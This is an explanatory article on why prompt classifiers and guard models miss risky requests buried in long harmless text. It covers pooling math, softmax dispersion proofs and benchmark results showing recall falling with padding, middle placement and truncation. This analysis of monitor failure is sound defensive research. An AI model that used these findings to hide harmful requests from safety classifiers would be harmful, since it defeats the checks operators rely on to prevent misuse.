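# Signal dilution in long prompts: why risk classifiers miss sparse evidence, and methods that ignore uninformative tokens

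## What does a prompt classifier read, and which tokens carry the evidence?

A prompt classifier is a program that reads what a person sends to a language model and assesses whether it is risky, for instance because it seeks help with a cyberattack. Companies that run language models use these classifiers alongside the model, and block or examine more closely the prompts they flag. A prompt may be thousands of words long, but the classifier must reduce it to one score. Signal dilution happens when a fixed amount of risky text affects that score less as more uninformative text surrounds it.

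If a 32,000-word document assembled from encyclopedia articles has a dangerous sixty-word request in the middle, the request makes up less than 0.2% of the text. The articles around it don't make it any safer, so a classifier should give the whole document the same label as the request alone. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) built a test on this pattern in *LongGuard*. They took short labelled samples from 17 safety benchmarks, surrounded each with Wikipedia text to reach lengths between 256 and 32,768 words, and checked whether a classifier still returned the original label. To keep the added text harmless, they ran every chunk of it through a set of existing classifiers and dropped the chunk if any of them marked it unsafe. As a result, practically all the evidence in the risky prompts is in one known place.

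### From text to activations

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Each layer of the model then computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. At any one layer, a prompt of n tokens therefore yields n activations, which a classifier has to turn into a verdict.

One way to do this is with a guard model, a separate language model that its developers have trained or prompted to label text safe or unsafe. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, trace the mainstream design to Llama Guard, whose developers fine-tuned a general language model to write out its verdict as text. The verdict depends on a single position. At the last token of its input the guard computes a score, the logit, for each possible next token, and Chen and colleagues express the decision as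 a margin:

margin = logit(unsafe) − logit(safe)

A positive margin means "unsafe". Information in the preceding thousands of tokens can affect the margin only if it reaches the activation at the last position.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the model it monitors. The model already computes these activations to answer the user, so the probe adds very little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that probes use about six orders of magnitude less computation than medium-sized language models doing the same job. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) attached probes to a three-billion-parameter model. These added between about 3,000 and 35 million parameters, while a typical guard model has seven or eight billion and has to be run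 separately. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their experiments informed the probes Google DeepMind now uses to monitor Gemini for cyberattack requests.

Using less compute does not seem to reduce accuracy much on ordinary benchmarks. Jiao and colleagues trained a small detector on the internal activations of four general models and compared it with guard models that other developers had fine-tuned from the same four. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses risky text or flags safe text. Averaged over seven benchmarks, their detector scored between 85.6 and 86.7, and the guard models scored between 70.7 and 83.4. However, safety benchmarks consist almost entirely of short text, so these scores do not measure accuracy on a 32,000-word document.

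### From token scores to a verdict

The simplest probe consists of one learned vector w, as long as an activation. Its dot product with the activation xᵢ of token i gives that token a score, w · xᵢ, which is high when the activation resembles those of risky prompts in the training data. A pooling rule then combines the token scores into one. The linear probe that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline takes the mean:

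S = (1/n) Σᵢ w · xᵢ

A further function squeezes S into the range from 0 to 1, and the system flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold.

Hard max keeps only the highest-scoring token. A last-token probe uses only the final token's activation, and a windowed probe averages over short runs of consecutive tokens and keeps the highest-scoring run. A probe can either score each token and pool the scores, or pool the activations and score the result. For a linear probe that takes the mean, both orders give the same number. The order matters for the maximum because the max pooling of Meyoyan and Del Corro takes the largest value in each coordinate separately, so the pooled vector can mix coordinates from many tokens and match none of them.

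Their results suggest how much the rule for combining tokens matters. On ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 user prompts with toxicity labels, fixed pooling of one model's activations reached an F1 of 73.5. A rule that learned a weight for each token reached 80.5, and a larger one that also let tokens interact reached 84.5. Some of that gain may come from better combining of layers, because they used the same rule for layers as for tokens.

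Lowering a classifier's threshold reduces its miss rate, the share of risky prompts it passes as safe, but raises its false alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags. McKenzie and colleagues studied "high-stakes" interactions, a category that covers serious medical questions as well as misuse. With false alarms held at 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Even at that rate, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would flag 10,000 of them. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of both kinds of error on a separate validation set, with the most weight on false alarms from traffic unrelated to cyberattacks. An operator who must keep false alarms rare can lower the threshold only slightly to catch risky prompts whose evidence is diluted.

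### Attention as a weighted average

Attention is a pooling rule in which the weights depend on the tokens themselves. In a probe it works with two learned vectors, a query q and a value vector v. The query determines how much each token counts, and the value vector determines what the token contributes:

1. Each token gets an attention score, aᵢ = q · xᵢ.
2. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one: αᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ).
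3. Each token also gets a value, v · xᵢ, and the output is the weighted average Σᵢ αᵢ (v · xᵢ).

The table works this through for the three tokens "cheap phone jammer", with invented scores and values.

| Token | Attention score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | −1 | −0.04 |
| phone | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | 0 | 0.00 |
| jammer | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | 4 | 3.38 |

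The attention output is 3.33, while a plain mean of the same values gives 1.00 and hard max gives 4. If the threshold is 2, attention and hard max flag the prompt, but the mean does not.

If we swap the attention scores of "cheap" and "jammer" and leave the values alone, the weight on "jammer" falls to 0.042, the output drops to −0.68, and the prompt passes, although the probe still gives "jammer" a value of 4. McKenzie and colleagues show a real prompt where their probe gave its high-stakes value to "jammer" but its largest attention scores to "research" and "purposes", and classified the prompt as low-stakes. Softmax also gives every token a nonzero weight, so each harmless token in a long document takes some weight from the rest.

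Language models use the same operation inside their layers, with many attention heads running in parallel. Each token has its own query, and the values are vectors instead of single numbers. Information reaches the last token of a guard model this way. Chen and colleagues sum that token's attention weights separately for the dangerous passage, the surrounding text and the guard's own template, giving three shares that add up to one. A guard model therefore also pools, but it does so across many heads and layers, with no single formula that an engineer could replace.

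### What makes a token indicative

An indicative token is one whose content or activation gives evidence that the prompt is risky. Most tokens in the encyclopedia document are uninformative. The indicative tokens are often not the alarming words. McKenzie and colleagues wrote a prompt in which someone collects a food delivery through emergency exit doors and worries about having done something wrong. Their probe classified the prompt as high-stakes, but the classification flipped when they deleted the word "emergency". Ethical-sounding words caused the opposite error, a low-stakes classification, for example in prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". They had already tried to limit this dependence on vocabulary by filtering out training examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words like "minor" or "trivial".

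The "emergency" test shows what the probe relies on, which can differ from what makes a prompt dangerous. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) sets a stricter standard for conversations in which an assistant went along with an unsafe objective. Removing the user's tokens selected as evidence should weaken the unsafe behaviour itself, and alarming vocabulary should not be the main reason those tokens were selected. The word "emergency" would fail that test because nothing harmful depends on it.

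A detector can also be built so that its score is the exact sum of contributions from each token. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) read the outputs of selected attention heads at the end of the user's instruction and measure how far each output points in a direction associated with refusals. An attention head's output is a sum over tokens, so each token's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by how far its value vector points in that direction, relative to a baseline from harmless prompts. In one example, a prompt requested the full script of a copyrighted film amid other text. In models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the tokens that named the request, such as "script", "movie" and the film's title, raised the score. Some of the other tokens raised it and some lowered it. This is a single prompt chosen as an illustration, so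 it doesn't show how often the evidence is concentrated so clearly in the tokens that name the request.

By the middle layers, a token's activation contains information that attention has brought in from earlier tokens, so a map of which tokens carry the evidence is not simply a list of dangerous words. If a prompt describes a weapon and then continues "how would I make one at home?", the word "one" is innocuous, but its activation can encode the weapon. In language models, information usually flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation of a name at the start of a prompt cannot reflect what the user later proposes to do with the thing named.

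Research on the related problem of detecting truth suggests that the position of the evidence varies. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares probes that judge, from a model's activations, whether a statement is true. One was trained on the last token of each statement and the other on all its tokens. The all-token probe did better except with two models on one dataset, where the probes performed about equally. Detecting risk is a different task, but McKenzie and colleagues likewise found last-token probes consistently poor at detecting high-stakes prompts.

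### Prompts have labels and tokens do not

Training data typically consist of whole prompts, each labelled safe or risky, with no labels showing which tokens are indicative. Labelling every token would take far longer, and annotators might disagree about where the evidence lies because each token's activation also contains information from its context.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) identifies collecting token labels as a main obstacle to training a guard that judges a model's response token by token, and describes a workaround. For each token in an unsafe response, the developers cut the text off at that point, have language models complete it, and use an existing guard to judge the completions. If the completions are unsafe, a language model judges the truncated text without the completions. The first token to fail both checks is labeled unsafe, as is every token after it. These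 labels suit a system that must stop a response in time, but they are less useful for finding evidence because harmless filler after the first unsafe token is also labeled unsafe.

Multiple-instance learning deals with the problem without any token labels. Its training examples are "bags" of instances, and only the bag has a label. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, had medical images in mind, where a doctor marks a tissue slide as malignant without marking the cells. If yₖ is the unknown label of instance k, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the label of the bag is

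Y = maxₖ yₖ

so one positive instance makes the whole bag positive. For the encyclopedia document, the bag is the prompt, the instances are its tokens, and a few positive tokens make the prompt risky.

Applying the formula directly would mean training a classifier with hard max, but Ilse and colleagues warn that this leads to vanishing gradients, meaning the learning signal becomes too weak to adjust the model. They use attention instead. A small neural network scores each instance, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weighted average of the instance vectors goes to a final classifier. Training adjusts all the parts together, using only the bag labels. If more weight on one kind of instance makes the predicted bag labels more accurate, training increases that weight, so the classifier can learn which tokens matter even though nobody has marked them. The paper is usually cited as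 the origin of attention pooling in multiple-instance learning, though Ilse and colleagues credit Pappas and Popescu-Belis with more limited versions in 2014 and 2017.

Prompts fit this framework imperfectly. Ilse and colleagues assume that the instances in a bag are independent and unordered, but tokens are neither. Shuffling the activations would not change an attention probe's output, so the probe can use word order only to the extent that the monitored model has already encoded it in the activations. Under the max formula, a single positive token is also enough to make the whole prompt positive. This describes one dangerous request among encyclopedia articles fairly well, but it is less accurate for the conversations that McKenzie and colleagues studied. They judged that the right label for those conversations often depended on every token, and the probes that used all the tokens performed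 best.

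## Why does adding harmless text weaken the evidence?

Mean pooling divides a fixed amount of weight equally among all the tokens of a prompt. If k of the n tokens are indicative, together they get k/n of the weight. Ten indicative tokens get 1% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 0.001% in a prompt of a million.

Attention does better because it can give indicative tokens higher scores. Suppose every uninformative token has the same attention score and every indicative token scores D above it. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the lower score can be set to 0. Each uninformative token then adds e⁰ = 1 to the softmax denominator and each indicative token adds e^D, and the indicative share is

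share = k·e^D / (k·e^D + n − k)

The ratio of the weight on indicative tokens to the weight on all other tokens is k : (n − k) under mean pooling and e^D·k : (n − k) under softmax attention. Attention therefore multiplies the odds by a constant, e^D, which is about 2,981 when D = 8. With that gap, a prompt can contain about 3,000 times as much uninformative text before the evidence is as diluted as under mean pooling, but each added uninformative token still lowers the indicative tokens' share of the weight.

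The table shows results for ten indicative tokens with a gap of 8. Each indicative token has an assumed value of 4, and every other token has a value of 0, to give the attention output a scale.

| Tokens in prompt | Share under mean pooling | Share under softmax | Attention output | Gap needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 97% | 3.87 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 75% | 3.00 | 6.9 |
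| 100,000 | 0.01% | 23% | 0.92 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 3% | 0.12 | 11.5 |

The last column comes from setting the share to one half and solving for the gap:

D = ln((n − k)/k)

Each tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the score gap needed. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version for a single relevant token and calls the effect "score dilution". To guarantee that token a 1 − ε share of the weight whatever the other n − 1 tokens are, its score must exceed each of theirs by ln((n − 1)(1 − ε)/ε). Raising the share from half to 90% adds another 2.2 to the gap at any length. The gap grows slowly, as the logarithm of length, but a trained probe has fixed parameters, and adding encyclopedia articles to a prompt doesn't raise the scores of the ten tokens that matter.

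Real text is harder than this example because uninformative tokens do not all have the same score. After exponentiation, the high background scores add more to the denominator than the low ones take away. If the background scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the average of exp(score) rises by a factor of e², which cuts the effective gap from 8 to 6. The indicative tokens then fall below half the total weight at about 4,000 tokens, instead of about 30,000 when the background scores are equal.

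Longer text also has more chances to include a token with an extreme score. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) bases its main theorem on the highest competing score. If the evidence has only a bounded advantage, that score eventually catches up as more competing tokens are added. Separately, the growing denominator can cause failure even when no single token outscores the evidence.

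### Thresholds set on short prompts

An operator who tuned the attention probe on prompts of up to 1,000 tokens would see outputs near 4 for risky prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and might set the threshold at 2. Once a prompt exceeds 29,820 tokens, the indicative tokens receive less than half of the attention weight and the output drops below 2. The system would therefore flag a prompt of 29,000 tokens but pass one of 30,000 containing the same request. With mean pooling, the ten indicative tokens produce an output of 0.4 on a 100-token prompt, so a threshold of 0.2 would miss the same request in prompts longer than 200 tokens.

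Lowering the threshold for longer prompts does not solve the problem, because harmless prompts do not always score 0. They can contain stray tokens that a probe scores highly, like "emergency" in the food-delivery prompt of McKenzie and colleagues. The softmax share depends only on the gap and on the fraction of tokens that score highly, so a harmless prompt of 10,000 tokens with one stray token gets the same 0.92 as a risky prompt of 100,000 tokens with ten indicative ones. Setting a separate threshold for each length avoids comparing these two prompts, but a harmless document of 100,000 tokens can also contain more stray tokens than a short one.

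Ordinary noise also limits detection, and this limit is easy to calculate for mean pooling. Suppose the token values vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging n of them leaves noise with a standard deviation of 1/√n, while the ten indicative tokens shift the average by 40/n. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore 40/√n, which is 4 at 100 tokens and 0.4 at 10,000. If the threshold is halfway between the expected averages with and without the indicative tokens, the probe's false positive and false negative rates are both about 2% at 100 tokens and 42% at 10,000, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Summing the values instead makes no difference, because it multiplies both the signal and the noise by n.

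### Attention dispersion

Attention dispersion describes the whole set of weights, without reference to which tokens are indicative. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, define it through the entropy of the weights:

H = −Σᵢ αᵢ ln αᵢ

The entropy H of the weights is 0 when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n tokens have equal weight. A weighting function shows complete dispersion if H / ln n approaches 1 as n grows, for every sequence of scores that stays within fixed bounds. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that softmax disperses completely at any fixed temperature, whereas functions that can assign a weight of exactly zero do not have to.

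In the running example, H / ln n rises from 0.38 at 1,000 tokens to 0.86 at 100,000 and 0.99 at a million. Softmax still distinguishes between the tokens, giving each indicative one 2,981 times the weight of an uninformative one at every length. But the indicative tokens' share of the total weight shrinks because the uninformative tokens increasingly outnumber them.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, had already proved the underlying result. Suppose that all attention scores lie between a minimum m and a maximum M, and call the spread δ = M − m. With temperature T, the argument takes two steps:

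1. The largest possible numerator for any token is exp(M/T), and the smallest possible denominator is n·exp(m/T). No weight can therefore exceed exp(δ/T)/n.
2. Swapping the extremes gives a lower limit of exp(−δ/T)/n in the same way.

Both limits shrink in proportion to 1/n, so every weight does too. For ten tokens with a spread of 8 and a temperature of 1, the upper limit on their combined share is 29,810/n. At a million tokens this is 2.98%, almost exactly the share in the table.

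The proof depends on scores being bounded, and Veličković and colleagues show that they are in ordinary transformers, which nearly all language models use. A vocabulary contains finitely many tokens, so the input vectors lie in a bounded region. Each layer is a continuous function and attention outputs are weighted averages, so the vectors stay within some larger bounded region, however many tokens there are. Any softmax head that attends to the whole input must therefore eventually disperse as the input grows.

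The length at which dispersion sets in grows exponentially with the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores, so it can be very long. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma models and measured the spread in every attention head. It averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. If ten indicative tokens had a gap that large, they would lose half the attention weight at around 3,000 tokens. But the widest spread in the smaller model was 14.8, which would postpone the loss to about 26 million tokens, and one head in the larger model reached 32.7. These spreads come from a single harmless file, so they don't show what gap a head gives to risky tokens. They do suggest that dispersion affects some heads but not others at ordinary document lengths.

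The same team also trained a small network with one attention head to report the class of the largest item in a set, using sets of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 81.3% at 256, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The attention weights became more spread out as the sets grew. Some of the decline in accuracy may instead have occurred because the item sizes came from a fixed interval, so the second-largest item is closer to the largest in a larger set. A long prompt can create the same difficulty if it contains harmless tokens that score nearly as high as the indicative ones.

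### How strong the signal must be

The running example takes the gap as given. A different approach is to ask how strong the evidence in the activations must be before the best possible classifier of a given type can find it. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, answer this for a simple model of the data. Each example has n tokens, and each token is a vector. In negative examples the vectors are pure noise, with every coordinate drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. In positive examples, k tokens in varying positions also contain a signal:

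xᵢ = zᵢ + θξ for the k indicative tokens, and xᵢ = zᵢ for the rest

Here zᵢ is the noise, ξ is a unit vector that is the same in every positive example, and θ is the strength of the signal.

*On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (Oymak, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) also modeled inputs with relevant and irrelevant tokens, but the relevant ones made up a constant fraction of the input. Longer inputs therefore contained proportionally more evidence, and length did not dilute it. Barnfield and colleagues keep k fixed while n grows, as when one request appears among more and more encyclopedia articles. They also add noise to the indicative tokens, which were noise-free in the earlier model.

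The error of the best linear classifier on mean-pooled tokens depends on the ratio θk/√n, because pooling shrinks the signal as 1/n but the noise only as 1/√n. This is also why the mean-pooling probe failed above. If the ratio grows without limit as n increases, the error goes to zero. If the ratio tends to zero, the classifier can do no better than always giving the more common label. In between, the error settles at some positive level. With k fixed, the signal strength θ must therefore grow faster than √n for the error to approach zero. Barnfield and colleagues prove the same requirement for a linear classifier that learns a separate weight vector for each position instead of pooling. Separate weights don't help because the signal's position changes from one example to the next, so there is no position to weight more heavily.

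An attention classifier needs a much smaller θ. Its error can go to zero as long as θ stays above √(2 ln n) by a fixed proportion. The proposition requires θ to grow only as the square root of a logarithm, although the paper's abstract describes the growth as logarithmic. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million multiplies √n by about 32 but √(2 ln n) by only 1.4.

√(2 ln n) is roughly the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If a classifier uses only the highest-scoring token, the signal only has to exceed the highest noise score. In their proof, Barnfield and colleagues construct such a classifier by pointing the query vector along ξ and letting its length go to infinity, so that softmax becomes hard max and puts all the weight on one token. They raise the decision threshold as n grows to keep it above the highest score that noise alone would produce.

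The proposition does not contradict the proof that softmax must disperse, because that proof requires bounded attention scores and an infinitely long query vector produces unbounded ones. The two logarithmic rates also describe different quantities, since ln n is the required gap between attention scores and √(2 ln n) is the required strength of the signal in the activations, before the query vector multiplies it. A deployed probe has one finite query vector and, unless its operator adjusts for length, one threshold. The proposition describes what attention pooling could achieve with the best settings for each length, and a probe tuned on short prompts may do far worse on long ones.

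Softmax also matters because giving one token more weight leaves less for the others. Barnfield and colleagues replaced it with a function that weights each token separately, from 0 to 1, and the requirement returned to √n. Their result assumes that the function gives some positive weight to a token with a score of zero. With symmetric noise, about half of the uninformative tokens score above zero whichever way the query vector points, so they keep at least that much weight. The result doesn't cover functions with a cut-off that training can raise.

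Dilution also makes training harder. In the procedure that Barnfield and colleagues analyse, the query vector starts at zero, so attention begins as mean pooling. After the first update, the classifier's output weights point only slightly towards ξ, and this alignment weakens as 1/√n. The second update uses this alignment to turn the query vector towards the signal. With enough training data, two updates are enough for attention to start giving more weight to the indicative tokens. With too little data, or badly chosen learning rates, the query vector can point the wrong way, and attention can then make more errors than mean pooling. Their numerical tests of the final error used inputs of ten tokens, so they confirm the formulas but don't show how training would go on a document of 100,000 tokens.

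### Where real prompts differ from the theory

Several of the theory's assumptions make classification easier than it is in practice. The negative examples contain no signal, whereas a harmless news report about a bombing may contain many tokens whose activations resemble those of a risky prompt. The theory also assumes that noise is independent from token to token, so it averages out quickly. But the tokens of a real document share a topic and an author, and attention has already mixed their activations, so their scores tend to rise and fall together and averaging removes less noise. Real activations also may not follow the normal distribution that the theory assumes. If extreme scores are more common than it predicts, the highest-scoring harmless token in a long document will score well above √(2 ln n), and the advantage of attention shrinks. Finally, the theory uses one fixed vector ξ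 to represent every kind of risk, although a request for malware and a plan for money laundering probably produce quite different activations.

Other assumptions often overstate the problem. The theory requires the signal to be spread out over possible positions, but people often put their request at the beginning or end of a prompt, and a classifier can learn to give those positions more weight. The number of indicative tokens can also grow with the text. A conversation about building a weapon may keep producing them, so that k/n stays roughly constant and added length does not weaken the evidence. The theory fits best when someone pastes a long harmless document around a short request, or when only one turn of a long conversation is dangerous.

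Like the max formula of multiple-instance learning, the theory treats each signal token as evidence by itself. When the risk comes from a combination of tokens, the activations must already represent that combination before any pooling rule can detect it.

### Why reading only the last token does not help

Dilution can also affect last-token probes and guard models, even though neither averages over the prompt when it computes its score. The last token of a prompt is usually a punctuation mark or part of a template, with no evidence of its own. Its activation gets information about the dangerous passage only through attention heads, whose outputs are softmax-weighted averages over tokens.

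Bansal and colleagues put a limit on how much can get through. Let α be the weight that a later token gives to the one relevant token, whose value vector is v*. Then for any direction u, the head's output o satisfies

u · o ≤ α (u · v*) + (1 − α) maxⱼ (u · vⱼ)

where the maximum runs over all the other tokens. If u is the direction that a classifier reads as risk, the relevant token contributes to it only in proportion to α. With the scores of the running example, a head at the end of a million-token prompt would take 97% of its output from the uninformative text. The averaging has moved from the probe into the model it reads.

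The limit applies to one attention layer, and a language model has dozens. Tokens just after the dangerous passage can attend to it while there are few other tokens to draw attention away. Their activations then contain evidence too, which increases k. Each layer also adds its output to the activation it received, so information about the passage survives at the passage's own positions even when attention elsewhere has dispersed. Veličković and colleagues note that later layers can amplify differences that an earlier layer has weakened, so a 3% share in one head doesn't imply a 97% loss in the final score. But the evidence has to reach the last position through some head, and if attention has dispersed in every head that could bring it there, no later layer can recover it.

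In the extreme case, different prompts produce practically identical activations at the last token. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. It proves that if information about position fades with distance, the two final activations become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. Computers store activations with limited precision, so at some length rounding removes the difference and the model must respond identically to both. The theorem covers only repeated final tokens, a narrower case than a request hidden among articles.

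Their experiments with Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, show a related failure. They gave it a series of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last element. At about 300 elements, it began to answer "one". It found a zero at the start of the series much more easily. This fits their analysis that, in a model where information flows only forward, an early token can reach the last position by many more paths than a late one. Results improved when they added a hint to check carefully or replaced the constant ones with alternating digits, so the failure depends on the instructions and the surrounding text as well as on length.

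A model that reasons in writing before it answers has more chances to find the evidence, but it processes the prompt through the same attention heads for every token it writes. Bansal and colleagues planted a one-line bug in a code repository and gave Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters between 5 and 10,000 lines of surrounding code. Accuracy fell sharply as the amount of surrounding code grew. Written reasoning helped with short inputs but hardly at all with the longest. It can help if the model gives the relevant passage substantial attention weight while generating one of the tokens, because it can then restate the passage near the end of the context. The same presumably applies to a guard model that explains itself before giving its verdict.

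Chen and colleagues measured this shift of attention in six guard models. They found that as the harmless text grew, the last token's attention moved from the unsafe passage to the harmless text, not to the guard's own template. When they repeated the unsafe passage to offset the dilution, it received a larger share of attention at the longest length they tested than at the shortest.

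## How much do guard models miss in long prompts, and is dilution the cause?

The attention measurements are part of a larger evaluation, in which Chen and colleagues ran 13 open guard models, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, on the short labelled passages embedded in filtered Wikipedia text. Two of the models, both from the Qwen3Guard family, can also answer "controversial". Chen and colleagues scored each of these twice, counting "controversial" as unsafe in a "strict" version and as safe in a "loose" one, which gives 15 sets of results.

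The 30,400 texts come in eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. The passage is unsafe in 17,600 of them. The passage is at one of five positions, from the start to the end of the text, and the Wikipedia text around it is either random or on a related subject. Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe texts that a guard labels unsafe, or 100% minus the miss rate. Safe recall is the share of harmless texts that it labels safe, or 100% minus the false alarm rate.

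Unsafe recall fell by an average of 50.1 percentage points across the 15 sets between the shortest and the longest texts. The table gives unsafe recall for six of the models and the change in their safe recall over the same range.

| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Change in safe recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | −1.2 |
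| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | +10.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | +10.5 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | +6.1 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% | −7.1 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | −26.8 |

WildGuard did slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard on texts of 256 words. At 32,768 words, WildGuard caught about one unsafe text in a thousand, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught more than two thirds. Benchmarks of short texts would not have shown an operator this difference.

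Chen and colleagues call the decline monotonic, which is true of the average, but three models recovered a little at the longest lengths. NemotronGuardV2 rose from 17.1% to 25.1% between 4,096 and 32,768 words, and NemotronGuardV3 and LlamaGuard4 rose by 2.8 and 0.3 points over the last doubling in length.

Average safe recall changed by only 1.30 points. The paper's text reports a fall, but the rows of its own table average to a rise. The change was small because safe recall rose in 11 of the 15 sets and fell in the other four. In the 11 sets it rose by 2.6 to 16.7 points, because the guards labelled more texts safe, including unsafe ones. ShieldGemma-9B called every text of 16,384 words or more safe. In the other four sets, between 6.5% and 39.7% of the outputs at the longest length contained no readable verdict, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors. WildGuard had the highest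 share of them, so part of its collapse is a failure to answer in the required format. An operator could flag every prompt that gets no readable verdict, which would catch more unsafe texts but also raise more false alarms.

### Repeating the passage instead of adding filler

Adding filler makes the unsafe passage a smaller share of the text, but it also makes the text longer. A guard might fail because of length alone, for instance if its developers trained it only on short examples. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues built a control set of 8,800 texts by repeating the unsafe passage until it filled the target length. These texts are as long as the padded ones, but everything in them is unsafe.

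Average recall over the 13 models (using the strict versions) fell from 76.0% to 25.1% when texts were lengthened with filler, and from 85.4% to 67.5% when they were lengthened with repetition. Length alone cannot explain the whole 50.9-point loss with filler, because repetition lowered recall by only 17.9 points. If the effects of length and filler add up, filler accounts for about 33 points, or two thirds of the loss. Filler lowers recall even at 256 words, about half a page, where recall is already 9.4 points lower than with repetition.

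The repeated texts contain more evidence than the filled ones, as well as a larger share of it. A 60-word passage fits into 32,768 words about 546 times. The control therefore shows that guards can usually recognise a long text as unsafe when the amount of evidence grows with the length. It cannot show how they would classify a long text containing a single undiluted passage, because a short passage that appears once in a long text is always diluted. The control set also contains no repeated safe passages, so a guard that flagged any heavily repetitive text would do well on it whatever the passage said.

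Chen and colleagues also grouped the filled texts by the passage's share of the words. For prompts, recall was 73.7% when the passage made up at least half the text and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. For model responses, recall was 83.5% and 33.6%. The drop is consistent with dilution, but low shares occur mainly in long texts, so this comparison can't separate dilution from length without the repetition control.

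Position mattered too, although moving a passage changes neither its share nor the length of the text. In prompts of 256 words, recall was 6.7 points higher for passages at the two ends than at the three positions between them. At 16,384 words, the difference was 30.9 points. A guard's attention heads can give higher scores to tokens near the start or end, which widens those tokens' score gap in the softmax formula. Dilution then sets in at longer lengths for a request at either end of a document than for one in the middle, and the average loss understates the loss in the middle.

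### Text beyond the input limit

Every guard model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. When a prompt is longer, the software around the guard may truncate it, cutting off the excess. The guard never receives the text that was cut, so changing how it weights tokens can't recover evidence there. If the software keeps only the first 8,192 tokens of a 43,600-token document, a short request at a random position has about a 19% chance of being kept.

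The context window limit can matter for ordinary inputs. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added Wikipedia documents to harmful queries and had to leave out Llama Guard 2 at eight documents, because most of the prompts exceeded its context window.

Dilution lowers recall gradually as filler accumulates on either side of the passage, whereas truncation removes a passage entirely or leaves it intact, depending on which side of the cut it falls. The repetition control does not distinguish the two, because a text made of repeated copies still contains many copies after truncation. Some of the 33 points could therefore come from truncation.

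A few results at the longest lengths do look like truncation. WildGuard builds on a Mistral model with a window of about 32,000 tokens, and 32,768 English words make roughly 43,600 tokens. Across the models, recall for passages at the very end of a prompt fell from 55.5% at 16,384 words to 31.3% at 32,768. Cutting off the end of the prompt would cause such a drop, and if the cut also removed the closing lines of the guard's template, it could produce unreadable verdicts. Chen and colleagues list context-window limits among the likely causes of the loss that remains in the repeated texts, but they did not test truncation separately.

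Most of the loss happens before the text outgrows the models' context windows. At 4,096 words, or about 5,500 tokens, the text fits the window of every base model in the evaluation, including ShieldGemma's 8,192 tokens. Average recall at that length is already down from 76.0% to 44.9%, which is 31 of the 51 points lost. ShieldGemma's recall is down from 41.5% to 6.7%, so truncation may explain only a small part of its fall to zero at 16,384 words.

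### Why attention falls so much less than length grows

In six of the guards, Chen and colleagues averaged the last token's attention over all heads and layers. As the texts grew 128-fold, the share of attention that went to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1.

If attention were uniform, the passage's share of attention would also have fallen 128-fold. It falls less in a head that scores the passage above the filler, because almost all of that head's weight is on the passage in the short text and much of it remains there in the long one. The table applies the softmax formula to a 60-token passage in texts of 340 and 43,600 tokens (roughly 256 and 32,768 words) and leaves out the guard's template.

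| Score gap | Share at 340 tokens | Share at 43,600 tokens | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6% | 0.14% | 128-fold |
| 4 | 92.1% | 7.0% | 13-fold |
| 6 | 98.9% | 35.7% | 2.8-fold |
| 8 | 99.8% | 80.4% | 1.2-fold |

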